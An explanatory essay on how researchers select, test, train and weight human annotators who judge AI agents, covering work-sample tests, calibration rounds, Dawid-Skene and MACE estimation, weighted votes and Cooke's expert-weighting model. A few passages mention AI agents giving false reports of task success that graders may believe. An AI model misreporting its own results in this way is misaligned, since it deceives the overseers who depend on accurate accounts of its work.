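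The small number of answers is a separate problem. The automated evaluator matched the experts on 23 of 30 answers (76.67%). With so few answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 59% to 88%, so the evaluator might be mediocre or very good. Narrowing that range would take more answers, however well qualified the experts are.

Collecting more answers costs money. Peng and colleagues' annotation took about 500 hours of skilled labour for 2,458 requirements, or about 12 minutes for all the labels on each one. They value the work at about $24,500, using a US reference rate of $49 an hour for skilled technical annotation. Grading for *GDPval* cost more per item. An expert grader took 109 minutes on average to assess a piece of work, which cost $86 in wages. OpenAI collected nine comparisons per model on each of 220 tasks. If every comparison took that long, grading one model would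 cost about $170,000, enough to buy about 45,000 judgements at the BASALT price of $3.75 each. The actual cost was probably lower, because the 109 minutes is for a grader's first encounter with a task, and later ones should go faster.

Even 45,000 cheap judgements would not correct a mistake that the crowd workers share, such as believing an agent's false report of success. But none of these projects reports how people without the credentials judged the same material, so their results cannot show how much the extra spending improved accuracy.

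### Annotators from inside the project

The cheapest experts are often the researchers themselves, or students in the same group, as with *GROOT*. They know the domain and the task, but they may also recognise their own agent and want it to win. Hiding the agents' names only partly solves this. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but warn that graders may still have guessed, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Their results show little sign of favouritism, since the graders OpenAI recruited ranked a competitor's model, Claude Opus 4.1, above all of OpenAI's own.

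Peng and colleagues had an internal group label the whole set, and neither that group nor the hired teams saw the other's answers. The researchers then rechecked every disagreement to produce the final labels. On coding trajectories, the internal group's balanced accuracy was 86.24%, more than eight points below the hired team's. Both groups' scores may be somewhat too high, because the researchers rechecked only disagreements, so a mistake that both groups made would count as correct. The paper does not describe the internal group's qualifications, so the gap could come from experience, the pilot that selected the hired team, or the training that team received afterwards.

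## The case for testing and training people on the judging itself

Peng and colleagues' pilot round and the entry test for OpenAI's Python developers were both work-sample tests. The case for such tests is that knowing facts and judging well are different skills, so a researcher who needs good judgements should test people's judging directly.

An experienced designer can miss the pentagon in the logo recording, and a good programmer can accept an agent's report of success without checking it. A test made of such recordings would catch both mistakes, as well as gaps in knowledge. If the test includes the two coal videos, a candidate who picks the left-hand agent loses the point, whether they didn't know the rule about pickaxes or didn't look at the inventory. The researcher doesn't have to work out which, and can explain the mistake afterwards, so the same examples also serve as training.

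### Ten examples with known answers

*SafeTutors* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) tested crowd workers in this way. Its benchmark covers AI tutors in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The tutors are chatbots rather than agents, but many of the items are multi-turn conversations that an annotator has to read as a whole. Each item is meant to elicit a particular kind of harm from a tutor, such as doing the thinking for a student. The workers had to decide whether the item belonged to its assigned risk category, one of 11.

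Candidates came from Prolific and needed a degree in a scientific or technical subject, professional English and an approval rate of at least 98%. They then took a test in which they confirmed or rejected the category already assigned to each of ten exchanges between a student and a tutor. The paper's main text gives the pass mark as 80% or more, but its appendix gives it as more than eight out of ten for crowd workers. Of 33 workers, 24 passed: eight of 11 in mathematics, eight of 12 in physics and eight of ten in chemistry.

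Unlike the *MCU* quiz, which everyone passed, this test excluded 27% of a group that already had relevant degrees and good records. Hazra and colleagues also tested the students who checked other aspects of the benchmark, and one physics undergraduate failed. The undergraduates' version had five sound questions and five flawed ones, so a candidate who called them all sound would score only 50%.

Ten items are still not many, and it matters which version of the pass mark is used. Workers also had to label 15 practice items and match the researchers' answers on at least 80% of them. The table gives the chance of passing for candidates of different ability, assuming that every item is equally hard and that nobody improves between the two tests.

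| Share of items the candidate judges correctly | At least 8 of 10 | At least 9 of 10 | At least 8 of 10, then 12 of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 5.5% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 38% | 15% | 11% |
| 90% | 93% | 74% | 88% |

The second test is worth having. Raising the pass mark on the first test to nine would keep out most of the mediocre judges but also a quarter of the good ones. Adding the practice round instead keeps out slightly more of the mediocre judges and only about an eighth of the good ones. Hazra and colleagues do not report how many people failed the practice round.

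Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) had used a similar test two years earlier in *Trust or Escalate*. Their annotators compared pairs of chatbot answers. Candidates needed a degree, an approval rate of at least 99%, and a score above 80% on ten examples that the researchers had written from their guidelines. Twenty-one people qualified. The paper does not give the number who tried, so it is unclear how selective the test was.

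An example in the guidelines illustrates how such a test differs from a knowledge quiz. Two chatbots explain how to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. One gives the rule as adding 32, then converts 10°C to 50°F, which is correct but doesn't follow from that rule. The other gives the right formula, multiply by 9/5 and then add 32. An annotator needs to be the kind of person who checks, but doesn't need to remember the formula, because the guidelines tell people to look things up when they are unsure.

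### Practice, discussion and doing the task oneself

Candidates who fall short may only need practice. In *SafeTutors*, the annotators studied a clearly safe, a clearly unsafe and a borderline example for each risk category, with an explanation of each label. The borderline examples are probably the most useful, since most people can recognise a clear case from the definition.

Many projects add a calibration round, in which several people judge the same few items alone and then compare their answers. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), three annotators each scored five sessions with a voice agent on eight dimensions. They then discussed their disagreements with a moderator and agreed on how to interpret the ambiguous parts of the scoring guide. They did not change the guide, and recorded their interpretations only in informal notes. The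 meeting may have made the three more consistent, but another team using the same guide would not know what they had agreed.

Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, gave three experts a two-hour training session with five practice annotations and a calibration round. The experts had at least three years' experience in machine learning. For each of 40 cases, they read an agent's code and trajectories, compared two sets of plans and programs that AI tools had written for evaluating that agent, and chose a winner on five dimensions. A case took 68 minutes on average. Agreement among the experts was extremely high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.923.

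The same study reports that the experts disagreed about the overall winner in eight of the 40 cases, which is hard to reconcile with the kappa. The agreement percentages imply that the experts split on at most eight of the 200 separate judgements. To produce eight disputed winners, each split would have had to fall in a different case and change its winner. The study may have counted any split as a dispute about the winner.

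A shorter training programme worked less well. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two annotators practised on a single episode and then answered three yes-or-no questions about each of 120 episodes of AI agents attempting customer-service tasks. They answered one of the questions a second time for every episode, and still agreed on only 74.2% of the episodes, with a kappa of 0.306. The kappa is low partly because both annotators usually answered yes. Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to lopsided answers, was 0.595. After both rounds, 80 of the 360 answers were still in dispute, and the annotators had to settle them in a meeting.

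The two studies differ in too many other ways, including the people, the questions and whether they asked for comparisons, to conclude that five practice items work and one does not.

Researchers can also use the first batch of real work as a check. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), three data scientists reviewed criticisms that automated evaluators had made of individual steps in agents' trajectories. They marked each criticism as correct, as pointing to the right step for the wrong reason, or as a false alarm. After practice and a group discussion, all three independently labelled the same 15 trajectories. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, was about 0.78. They then divided the rest of the dataset, which covers 225 trajectories, so that only one person labelled each trajectory.

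Labelling later trajectories only once saved a lot of money, because each took 20 to 30 minutes and labelling everything three times would have roughly tripled the work. But later mistakes no longer show up as disagreements. If one reviewer grew more lenient after a month, the agreement figure of 0.78 would stay the same. Pisupati and colleagues had a senior annotator review some of the work periodically, which would help.

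Repeating items is a cheaper way to notice such changes. *ESC-Skills* (2026), a study of emotional-support chatbots, trained annotators on five items with reference scores, then showed them 5% of the real items twice. It excluded anyone whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale for more than a fifth of the repeated items. This catches people who click at random, but not someone who gives every answer a four.

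*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on websites and phone apps with added nuisances such as pop-ups, delays and misleading labels. Annotators did each task themselves before judging an agent's attempt at it, with the stated purpose of confirming that a person could still complete it. But doing the task also teaches annotators what no general quiz would cover, such as which button really closes a pop-up and what the page looks like when an order has gone through. Similarly, a newcomer to Minecraft who tried to collect coal by hand would learn in 15 seconds that it requires a pickaxe.

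Wu and colleagues did not measure whether this improved anyone's verdicts. All four annotators were on the research team and had studied such agents for at least two years, so they had less to learn than a crowd worker would. The method also suits tasks of a few clicks better than tasks that take a professional all day.

### Replacing one hard question with several easy ones

Good instructions can reduce how much an annotator needs to know. *MineExplorer* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divided each Minecraft task into milestones. Annotators watched a video of the agent and had to follow a tutorial strictly. They judged whether the agent had completed each milestone and whether the automatic checker's rule for that milestone was sensible. Uncertain cases went through a second round of checks.

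Ju and colleagues describe a failed attempt that resembles the invented coal example. The agent had to mine coal and then trade with a villager for an iron helmet. About two seconds into the video, it began mining a block of coal ore, but it got no coal and wandered off. An annotator rating the whole attempt might give it some credit for mining, but one who has to say whether the agent obtained coal has a reason to check the inventory and can answer correctly without knowing the rule about tools.

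Whoever writes the milestones still has to know the game. Ju and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by removing tasks that depend on knowledge specific to Minecraft, and kept 1,497 of the 3,382 tasks in the *MCU* collection. A model sorted the tasks, and its instructions listed mining iron ore among those that a person who had never played could work out from common sense. Such a person might well guess that mining needs a pickaxe, but not that a wooden pickaxe can't mine iron ore.

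Some verdicts depend on rules that annotators can't infer from domain knowledge. Under the written standard in *OSReward*, an agent fails if it did not obtain or verify its answer through the software it was using, even if the answer is right. Suppose an agent is asked to find a museum's closing time on the museum's website, but gives the correct time from memory instead. An annotator who knows the museum would probably pass the agent, which would be wrong under this standard. The rule makes sense because an agent that doesn't check its answer may be wrong the next time, but annotators need to be told about the rule before they can apply it.

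*OSReward* had a written standard but still used three people to label each trajectory independently, and two senior reviewers discussed every case on which the three disagreed. Labelling and checking took roughly 800 hours for a final set of 1,019 trajectories, or about 47 minutes each.

### Whether the extra effort pays

The best controlled evidence comes from simpler work than judging agents. In *Comparing Person- and Process-centric Strategies for Obtaining Quality Data on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, Mitra, Hutto and Gilbert (2015) experimentally compared selecting and training workers with other kinds of quality control, including financial incentives, using about 68,000 annotations of short items such as photographs and tweets. Screening workers for the relevant cognitive skills and training them to label the material produced clearly better annotations than the control conditions. It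 also improved quality more than Bayesian Truth Serum, a bonus scheme that uses workers' predictions of other people's answers.

This supports the general idea, because the screening tested an ability the work required and the training taught the work itself. It is uncertain how far the result carries over to judging agents. Labelling a tweet takes seconds, and a short lesson may cover most of the mistakes an annotator could make, but there are many more ways to misjudge a trajectory of a hundred steps.

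Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023), in *Needle in a Haystack*, looked for Mechanical Turk workers who could judge summaries of documents. Candidates took a qualification test, then a second round that checked whether they could maintain quality over a larger workload. Only 12 of 200 passed both. These workers agreed strongly with one another, but their agreement with experts on part of the data was disappointing, and the researchers concluded that the workers needed further training in correctness.

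Losing 94% of candidates is an extreme case, but long training does drive people away. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (2022), a study of how to evaluate chatbots, tried to use three groups of evaluators and asked each to judge five conversations on eight tasks as a trial. After two weeks, only the group of dedicated workers with experience of labelling language data had finished. The groups were paid differently, so the training may not have been the reason the others didn't finish. In earlier trials, annotators had said that the training helped them understand the tasks but added to the work.

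Passing a test does not guarantee good work later. In *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), a study of AI feedback on fiction, annotators completed a tutorial and then a qualifying quiz on three stories that experts had already labelled. After every batch, the researchers still checked how often each annotator agreed with the others and how long they spent on each story. They discarded the work of people who failed these checks and had others redo about 360 responses.

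The studies of agents and tutors lack the comparison that would show whether testing and training people on the judging improves their labels. Hazra and colleagues report no labels from the nine workers who failed, so we can't tell how much worse those workers would have done. Zhou and Pisupati and their colleagues measured agreement only among people who had completed the training. The training might have contributed to the high agreement they found, or three experienced professionals might have agreed nearly as well without it.

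### Who supplies the right answers

A work-sample test is only as good as its answer key, and the researchers usually write the key themselves. Jung and colleagues say their test was meant to find people who "understand and carefully follow our guidelines". That is a different aim from finding people who are right, though they are often the same people.

They coincide when the answer is a matter of fact, as with the temperature formula or the coal, but they can differ when the answer depends on a definition. In one *SafeTutors* example, a student says, "I'm bored, can we talk about something else?" The item came labeled as a motivational risk, which the researchers count as wrong because the item better fits the category for off-topic questions. A teacher with 20 years' experience might reasonably say that boredom is a motivation problem.

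Another pair of examples is even harder to judge. One student thinks that Newton's second law is F = ma² and asks for help applying it. The researchers call this question valid because students plausibly make that mistake. Another student asks the tutor to use the "fact" that the integral of sin(x) is cos(x), and the researchers call this question invalid because it presents the error as correct knowledge. Someone who knows both subjects will see a mistake in each question but can't tell from that knowledge alone which one the researchers accept.

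The doctoral students who checked the categories had the same trouble. Of the labels they questioned or called borderline, 23.4% involved confusion between cognitive and metacognitive risks, and 18.7% involved confusion between the two categories in the boredom example.

Researchers should often select annotators who agree with their answer key. If *OSReward* defines success as an answer that the agent verified, an annotator who passes unverified answers is making a mistake, however well they know the subject. But selecting for agreement can exclude good annotators when the key is wrong. Suppose a researcher who believes that players can mine ore by hand writes a ten-item test, and this belief makes two of the answers in the key wrong. A candidate who judges all ten items correctly scores eight. If the pass mark is nine, everyone who applies the correct rule fails, while a candidate who shares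 the researcher's misconception can get full marks. Training people on the same key would make this worse, because it would teach the misconception to people who did not have it.

A scoring guide can also favour one side without containing any factual error. Zhou and colleagues compared their own system, EvalAgent, with a simpler approach. They built EvalAgent to produce a few focused measures and short programs, and their guide gave 55% of the weight to the relevance of the measures and the quality and complexity of the code. The experts preferred EvalAgent in 79.5% of their judgements. This was not favouritism, because they didn't know which system had produced which material, and many developers would also prefer short programs. But the high kappa is only evidence that the experts applied the guide in the same way, and the guide could still have been the wrong one.

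A similar caution applies to *RealGUINoise*, which instructed annotators to follow the researchers' scoring guide rather than their own standards. An automated evaluator given the same guide matched their verdicts on task completion 94% of the time. If the guide for a task left out something important, both the annotators and the evaluator would tend to miss it.

Researchers can make the answer key less dependent on their own opinions. For tasks with a checkable result, the game's inventory or the software's database can supply the answer, even if the annotators will later judge tasks without such a check. For other tasks, outside experts can label the examples separately before seeing the researchers' answers.

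A test that uses only examples on which outside experts all agree is fair, because no candidate fails over a matter of opinion, but those examples are mostly easy. *OSReward* has a subset of 284 especially hard trajectories, and most of them are cases on which its own annotators had split. Without such cases, the test would give the researcher little idea of how candidates will handle the trajectories that most need a careful judge.

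## The case for weighting answers instead of excluding people

On the *MCU* quiz, a candidate who marks 18 of the 25 boxes correctly scores 72% and fails. A candidate who marks 19 correctly scores 76% and passes, and their verdicts count as much as those of someone who scored 100%. The pass mark therefore treats 18 and 19 differently, although a single lucky guess can explain that difference, and treats 19 and 25 the same, although a lucky guess can hardly explain a gap of six boxes.

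Weighting lets researchers combine answers from weak and strong annotators while counting the strong annotators' answers for more. A weak annotator's answer still adds a little information. Researchers can also set the weights after the judging and try other weights to see whether the result changes. If they turn people away beforehand, they have no answers from those people to reconsider.

### The best weight for independent votes

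Take a question with two possible answers, such as whether the left or the right agent did better, and assume that each answer is equally likely before anyone votes. Annotator $i$ is right with probability $p_i$, and the annotators make their mistakes independently. A vote for the left agent is then $p_i/(1-p_i)$ times as likely if the left agent really did better as it is if the right agent did. Because the votes are independent, these ratios multiply:

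$$\frac{P(\text{left better} \mid \text{votes})}{P(\text{right better} \mid \text{votes})} = \prod_{i \text{ voted left}} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i} \times \prod_{i \text{ voted right}} \frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

The left agent is the better bet when the result is above 1. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the researcher can give each annotator the weight

$$w_i = \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

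and choose the side with the larger total. Nitzan and Paroush published this rule in 1982. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, prove that under these assumptions no other way of combining the votes makes fewer errors.

An annotator who flips a coin gets a weight of 0. One who is correct 60% of the time gets 0.405, and one who is correct 90% of the time gets 2.197. An annotator who is wrong more than half the time gets a negative weight, so their vote for one agent counts as evidence for the other.

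With three annotators whose accuracies are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, a simple majority is right when at least two of them are:

$$0.9 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 + 2 \times (0.9 \times 0.6 \times 0.4) + 0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.792$$

An unweighted majority vote is less accurate than the best annotator alone, because the other two sometimes outvote a correct verdict. In the weighted vote, the other two have a combined weight of 0.811 against the best annotator's 2.197, so the best annotator always decides the result, which is right 90% of the time.

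The researcher could have got the same 90% by excluding the two weaker people. Weighting does better than exclusion only when the weaker annotators can occasionally correct the strong one. For example, if one annotator is 90% accurate and four are 70% accurate, relying on the best one gives 90.0% accuracy, and an equal vote of all five gives 89.0%. A weighted vote gives 91.7%, because it overrules the best annotator only when all four others disagree. At the BASALT price of $3.75 per judgement, the four extra annotators add $15 per comparison for a gain of 1.7 points. If a cheap test can identify the best annotator in advance, hiring only that person may be better value.

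The exact form of the weights matters less than one might expect from the formula. Berend and Kontorovich also considered the cruder weight $p_i - \tfrac12$. They conjecture that, when the accuracies are known, using this weight instead lowers accuracy by at most one-sixteenth, or 6.25 percentage points.

### Putting a quiz score into the formula

The formula uses each annotator's chance of giving a correct verdict. If a researcher substitutes quiz scores for those chances, someone with 25 out of 25 gets an infinite weight and overrules any number of people with 24, each of whom has a weight of 3.18. If two people with perfect scores disagree, the formula gives no answer.

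Short tests are also noisy. Someone who would get 80% of a very large set of questions right should have a weight of 1.39. On a ten-question test, this person has an 11% chance of a perfect score, which would give an infinite weight, and a 12% chance of getting six or fewer right, which would give a weight of 0.41 or less.

Berend and Kontorovich derive a smoothed weight that deals with both problems. If an annotator gets $k$ out of $m$ questions right, it is

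$$w = \ln\frac{\alpha + k}{\beta + m - k}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ work like right and wrong answers that everyone has before the test begins. Setting both to 1 amounts to assuming that every accuracy from 0 to 100% was equally likely beforehand.

| Share of answers correct | Unsmoothed weight | Smoothed, 10 questions | Smoothed, 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | infinite | 2.40 | 4.62 |
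| 90% | 2.20 | 1.61 | 2.11 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 1.10 | 1.35 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Smoothing pulls the weights towards zero, more strongly when the test is short. A researcher who knows that annotators are typically right about 70% of the time could use $\alpha = 7$ and $\beta = 3$ instead. A perfect score on ten questions would then get a weight of 1.73, and five out of ten would still get 0.41, because the researcher would attribute part of the poor result to bad luck.

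Berend and Kontorovich simulated panels of five people with randomly drawn accuracies. The smoothed weights did best at every test length, while the unsmoothed log-odds weights needed about 60 test questions per person to beat even the crude weights. In a second simulation, with accuracies chosen to make the crude weights do badly, the unsmoothed weights needed about 13 questions, so ten would be too few in either case.

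Smoothing doesn't correct for the difference between knowing facts and judging well. The invented non-player who got 23 of 31 boxes right on the BASALT quiz would have a smoothed weight of 0.98, which is right for someone who gives the correct verdict 73% of the time. But this person picks the wrong agent when shown the two coal videos, and the right weight on such comparisons would be negative. An expert player who skims the videos would also get too much weight.

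To learn how accurate annotators with a given quiz score are, a researcher needs people who have taken the quiz and also judged videos with known answers. Those verdicts measure their accuracy directly, so the quiz is hardly necessary for them. It could still help set weights for later annotators who take only the quiz.

Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, used a knowledge quiz to weight people's estimates. Participants estimated the chance that each of 25 published findings in the social and behavioural sciences would hold up when other researchers repeated the study. Beforehand, they could take a quiz on statistics and research methods, and one of the rules for combining their estimates gave more weight to people with higher scores. Hanea and colleagues treated the quiz as the closest available substitute for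 questions of the same kind as the real task, but they caution that it covered knowledge of the subject better than skill in expressing uncertainty as a probability.

They compared the quiz rule with many others, including rules based on the length of people's comments and the variety of their reasons. Most performed about equally well, and most did better than the plain average or the median. In a preliminary analysis, people who gave more distinct reasons were also more accurate. Contests like BASALT already collect written justifications and could try using them to weight answers, though workers who learned that longer justifications counted for more would soon write more.

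### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Researchers often have no known answers to test people on. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate each person's accuracy from the answers alone, assuming that people who usually agree with the consensus are usually right. *DAiSEE* (2016) used this method to combine annotators' labels of how bored, confused, engaged or frustrated people appeared in a collection of video clips.

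In a simplified version, three annotators, A, B and C, each pass or fail ten trajectories. All three agree on one trajectory. Of the other nine, A is outvoted on one, B on four and C on four.

1. The majority verdict on each trajectory becomes the provisional answer.
2. A matches the provisional answers nine times out of ten, and B and C match them six times each.
3. These rates give A a weight of 2.197 and the others 0.405 each. On the trajectory where A stood alone, A now wins by 2.197 to 0.811, and the answer changes.
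4. With the new answers, A matches all ten and B and C match five each. Another round changes nothing, so the procedure stops.

The final answers are the same as A's. That may well be right, since B and C contradicted each other on eight of the ten trajectories and can't both be good judges. But nobody has checked A's verdicts against known answers.

Dawid and Skene's actual model works with probabilities instead of switching answers outright. It also gives every annotator a confusion matrix, a table of how often that person gives each answer when a particular answer is true. Write $\pi^{(j)}_{\ell k}$ for the chance that annotator $j$ answers $k$ when the truth is $\ell$, and $\rho_\ell$ for the share of items whose true answer is $\ell$. The probability that $\ell$ is the right answer to item $i$ is then

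$$P(y_i = \ell \mid \text{answers}) \propto \rho_\ell \prod_j \pi^{(j)}_{\ell,\,k_{ij}}$$

where $k_{ij}$ is the answer that annotator $j$ gave. The computer alternates between working out these probabilities and using them to re-estimate the confusion matrices and shares. The implementation in *Identify ambiguous tasks combining crowdsourced labels by weighting Areas Under the Margin* (2022) stops by default when the likelihood, which measures how well the model fits the answers, changes by no more than 0.000001 between rounds.

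A confusion matrix is useful for annotators who are too lenient or too harsh, because it lets their passes and fails carry different weights, while a single accuracy figure would give both the same weight. Suppose a lenient reviewer passes 95% of good attempts and 40% of bad ones. This reviewer is 12 times as likely to fail a bad attempt as a good one (0.60/0.05), but only 2.4 times as likely to pass a good attempt as a bad one (0.95/0.40). If the weights are the natural logs of these ratios, a fail gets 2.48 and a pass gets 0.86.

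The extra detail requires more data. In BASALT, where the answer could be left, right or a draw, each worker's confusion matrix would have six numbers to estimate. In *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013) proposed a simpler model that would need only three. MACE, short for multi-annotator competence estimation, assumes that on each item an annotator either gives the right answer or guesses. It estimates how often each person guesses and which answers they favour when they do. Someone who guesses 40% of the time on a two-way question, with no preference for either side, will be right 80% of the time (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5).

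MACE works well when the main problem is annotators who don't try. It identifies someone who clicks "left" on every comparison as a constant guesser and gives their answers almost no weight. But the model assumes that a guess has nothing to do with the true answer. An annotator who wrongly believes that punching ore yields coal isn't guessing, and gets the same kind of video wrong every time. If most of the annotators share that belief, MACE will rate them all as highly competent.

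Some researchers skip the estimates and remove the ratings that stand out. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2020), in *KPQA*, had ten Mechanical Turk workers rate the correctness of each machine-written answer from 1 to 5. For each rating they calculated a z-score, its distance from the average of the ten in standard deviations. They treated ratings with a z-score above 1 as noise, removed up to five of them per answer and averaged the rest, which left about seven ratings per answer.

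This filter would remove many ratings even if every worker were careful. When ratings follow a bell curve, about 32% lie more than one standard deviation from the average. Lee and colleagues removed about that share, so the number removed is no evidence that those ratings were careless. They report good agreement (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82 on one dataset and 0.73 on the other), but they calculated it after filtering, and removing the ratings that disagree most tends to raise agreement.

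The filter is also risky when only a few raters notice a mistake. If eight people rate an answer 5 and two rate it 1 because they spot a fatal error, the average is 4.2 and the standard deviation is 1.6. The two low ratings are two standard deviations from the average, so the filter removes them and the answer's average rises to 5.

### Weighting experts by known answers

Roger Cooke's classical model avoids this danger by scoring people against the truth. Analysts have used it for questions about nuclear safety, volcanic hazards and food-borne disease. Along with the questions they want answered, analysts ask experts calibration questions, whose answers the experts don't know but the analysts know or will soon learn. In one example from *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020), experts were asked how many of 11,277 samples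 of ground beef had tested positive for Salmonella, and the correct answer was 200.

Experts give three figures for each quantity: a low one that they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle one with even odds, and a high one that the truth has a 5% chance of exceeding. These figures divide the possible values into four intervals, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, explain how the model checks this. For $n$ questions it compares the observed shares $s$ with the expected shares $p$ by calculating

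$$2n \sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

and then finds the probability of a value at least this large if the expert's stated chances were accurate. That probability is the expert's score for statistical accuracy. An expert whose ten true values fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 in the four intervals scores 0.83. One whose values fall 3, 2, 2 and 3 gave ranges that missed the truth six times, and scores 0.0018.

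The classical model multiplies each expert's statistical accuracy score by an informativeness score, which rewards narrow ranges, and the product determines the expert's weight. Informativeness varies much less between experts than statistical accuracy does, so narrow ranges rarely make up for poor accuracy. The analyst usually also sets a minimum for statistical accuracy and gives no weight to anyone below it, so the classical model has a pass mark too.

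Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 32 of 33 studies in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017), when tested on the same calibration questions that produced them. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) raised the harder question of whether they also do better on new questions. Clemen removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others and checked the prediction for the missing question. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, but if the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favorable would still occur about one time in five. Cooke (2008) called performance on new questions the most important issue that Clemen had raised.

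Cooke's main objection is that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights, because it favours experts who did badly on the missing question. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with two experts who put a coin's chance of heads at 80% and 20%. After five heads and five tails, both have done equally well, and their weighted average is 50%. Removing one of the tails makes the first expert look four times as good as the second. The new average then gives only a 32% chance to tails, the result it has to predict. The reverse happens when a head is removed. Over ten tosses, the combined forecast looks about a hundred times worse than it should.

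Later analyses therefore held back larger groups of questions. Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014) split the questions in each of 62 studies in every possible way. Colson and Cooke used 80% of the questions to set the weights and the rest to test them, and Cooke and colleagues extended that analysis to 49 studies.

| Analysis | Studies | Studies in which Cooke's weights beat equal weights on held-back questions |
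|---|---|---|
| Clemen | 14 | 9 |
| Eggstaff and colleagues | 62 | 45 |
| Colson and Cooke | 33 | 26 |
| Cooke and colleagues | 49 | 42 |

The 49 studies include the 33, so these are not four independent confirmations. In 2009, however, Lin and Cheng found no significant difference across 40 older studies, though Colson and Cooke doubt that Lin and Cheng's code reproduced the model correctly.

The favourable results also depend on Cooke's own measure, which multiplies statistical accuracy by informativeness. Equal weights had better statistical accuracy on the held-back questions in the 49 studies, averaging 0.54 against 0.43 for Cooke's weights. Cooke's weights scored higher overall because they gave narrower ranges. They are probably the better choice for someone who wants narrow ranges, but less clearly so for someone who mainly wants the ranges to contain the truth as often as they should.

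The same 49 studies provide better evidence that experts differ in skill. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, so that each imaginary expert had a random mixture of real experts' answers. If skill differences were only luck, the real panel's average statistical accuracy should land in the top 5% of the shuffled results in two or three studies, but it did so in 20. Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck could still account for the differences in about a fifth of the panels, where weighting would have no real skill differences to use.

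The choice of questions matters too. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, Nane and Cooke attribute 55% of the variation in where the truth fell within the experts' forecasts to differences between questions, and less than 2% to differences between experts. In their newer comparison of weighting methods, Cooke's optimised weights averaged 0.54 for statistical accuracy and equal weights averaged 0.31. But this time they used the same questions to set the weights and to test them, so the result does not settle Clemen's question.

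For annotators, the closest equivalent to a calibration question is a video with a known verdict, as in a work-sample test. Cooke's results therefore support weighting people by the accuracy of their past verdicts more strongly than by their score on a knowledge quiz covering topics such as beds and zombies.

### Expertise in learning from preferences

Developers also use people's comparisons to train models, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A reward model learns to predict which of two outputs people prefer, usually on the assumption that all annotators judge in the same way. According to the review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), several studies, from Jeon and colleagues in 2020 to Freedman and colleagues in 2026, instead give each annotator a number $\beta$ for reliability or expertise. In a common form of the model, annotator $j$ prefers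 A to B with probability

$$P_j(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta_j (r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the qualities of the two outputs. A $\beta$ of 0 describes someone who chooses at random, and a high $\beta$ someone who nearly always picks the better output.

This model is closely related to the weighted vote. When A is better, the log-odds of a correct choice are $\beta_j (r_A - r_B)$, so an annotator's vote carries less weight when the two outputs are close in quality. For example, an annotator with a $\beta$ of 1 picks the better output 90% of the time when quality differs by 2.2, but only 60% of the time when it differs by 0.4.

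A model like this would also suit contests between agents. A weighted vote needs several people to judge the same pair of videos, but with this model the researcher estimates the agents' qualities and the annotators' reliabilities together. A comparison that only one person judged therefore still contributes, as long as others have judged the same agents in other videos.

The review objects that a single $\beta$ stays the same in every context. A Minecraft player who builds beautifully but has never mined iron should get a high $\beta$ for the village house and a low one for ore. Annotators also differ in values as well as expertise. If most people prefer short answers, the model may assign a low $\beta$ to a careful annotator who prefers thorough ones, as if a difference in taste were incompetence. Personalised reward models, which use information about the annotator to predict that person's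 own preferences, handle this better, but the researcher must still decide whose preferences should count.

### Votes that share a mistake

Berend and Kontorovich consider independence the only truly restrictive assumption behind the log-odds weights. Ten annotators who each have an accuracy of 0.6 have a combined weight of 4.05, enough to overrule one annotator with an accuracy of 0.9. If all ten learned the game from the same misleading video and make the same mistakes, their votes amount to one opinion with a weight of 0.405, but the formula counts it ten times.

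The problem gets worse when researchers infer accuracy from agreement. For example, five annotators might each compare the same 20 pairs of Minecraft videos. On 12 pairs, everyone picks the right agent. The other eight depend on the rule about coal, which two of the annotators know and three don't, so the majority is wrong on all eight. In the simplified procedure, the three novices match the provisional answers on all 20 pairs, and the two experts match them on 12. With smoothing, each novice gets a weight of 3.04 and each expert gets 0.37, and further rounds don't change the weights or the answers.

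So far the answers are no worse than those of a simple majority, but the weights can now cause errors on other pairs. On another pair, two novices might overlook a failed task that the third novice and both experts notice. A simple vote would get this right by three to two, but the weighted vote would get it wrong by 6.09 to 3.78. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) describes a general trade-off in which Dawid and Skene's method estimates workers' abilities accurately when its model of their errors is correct but can lose accuracy when the model is wrong, while majority voting is more robust.

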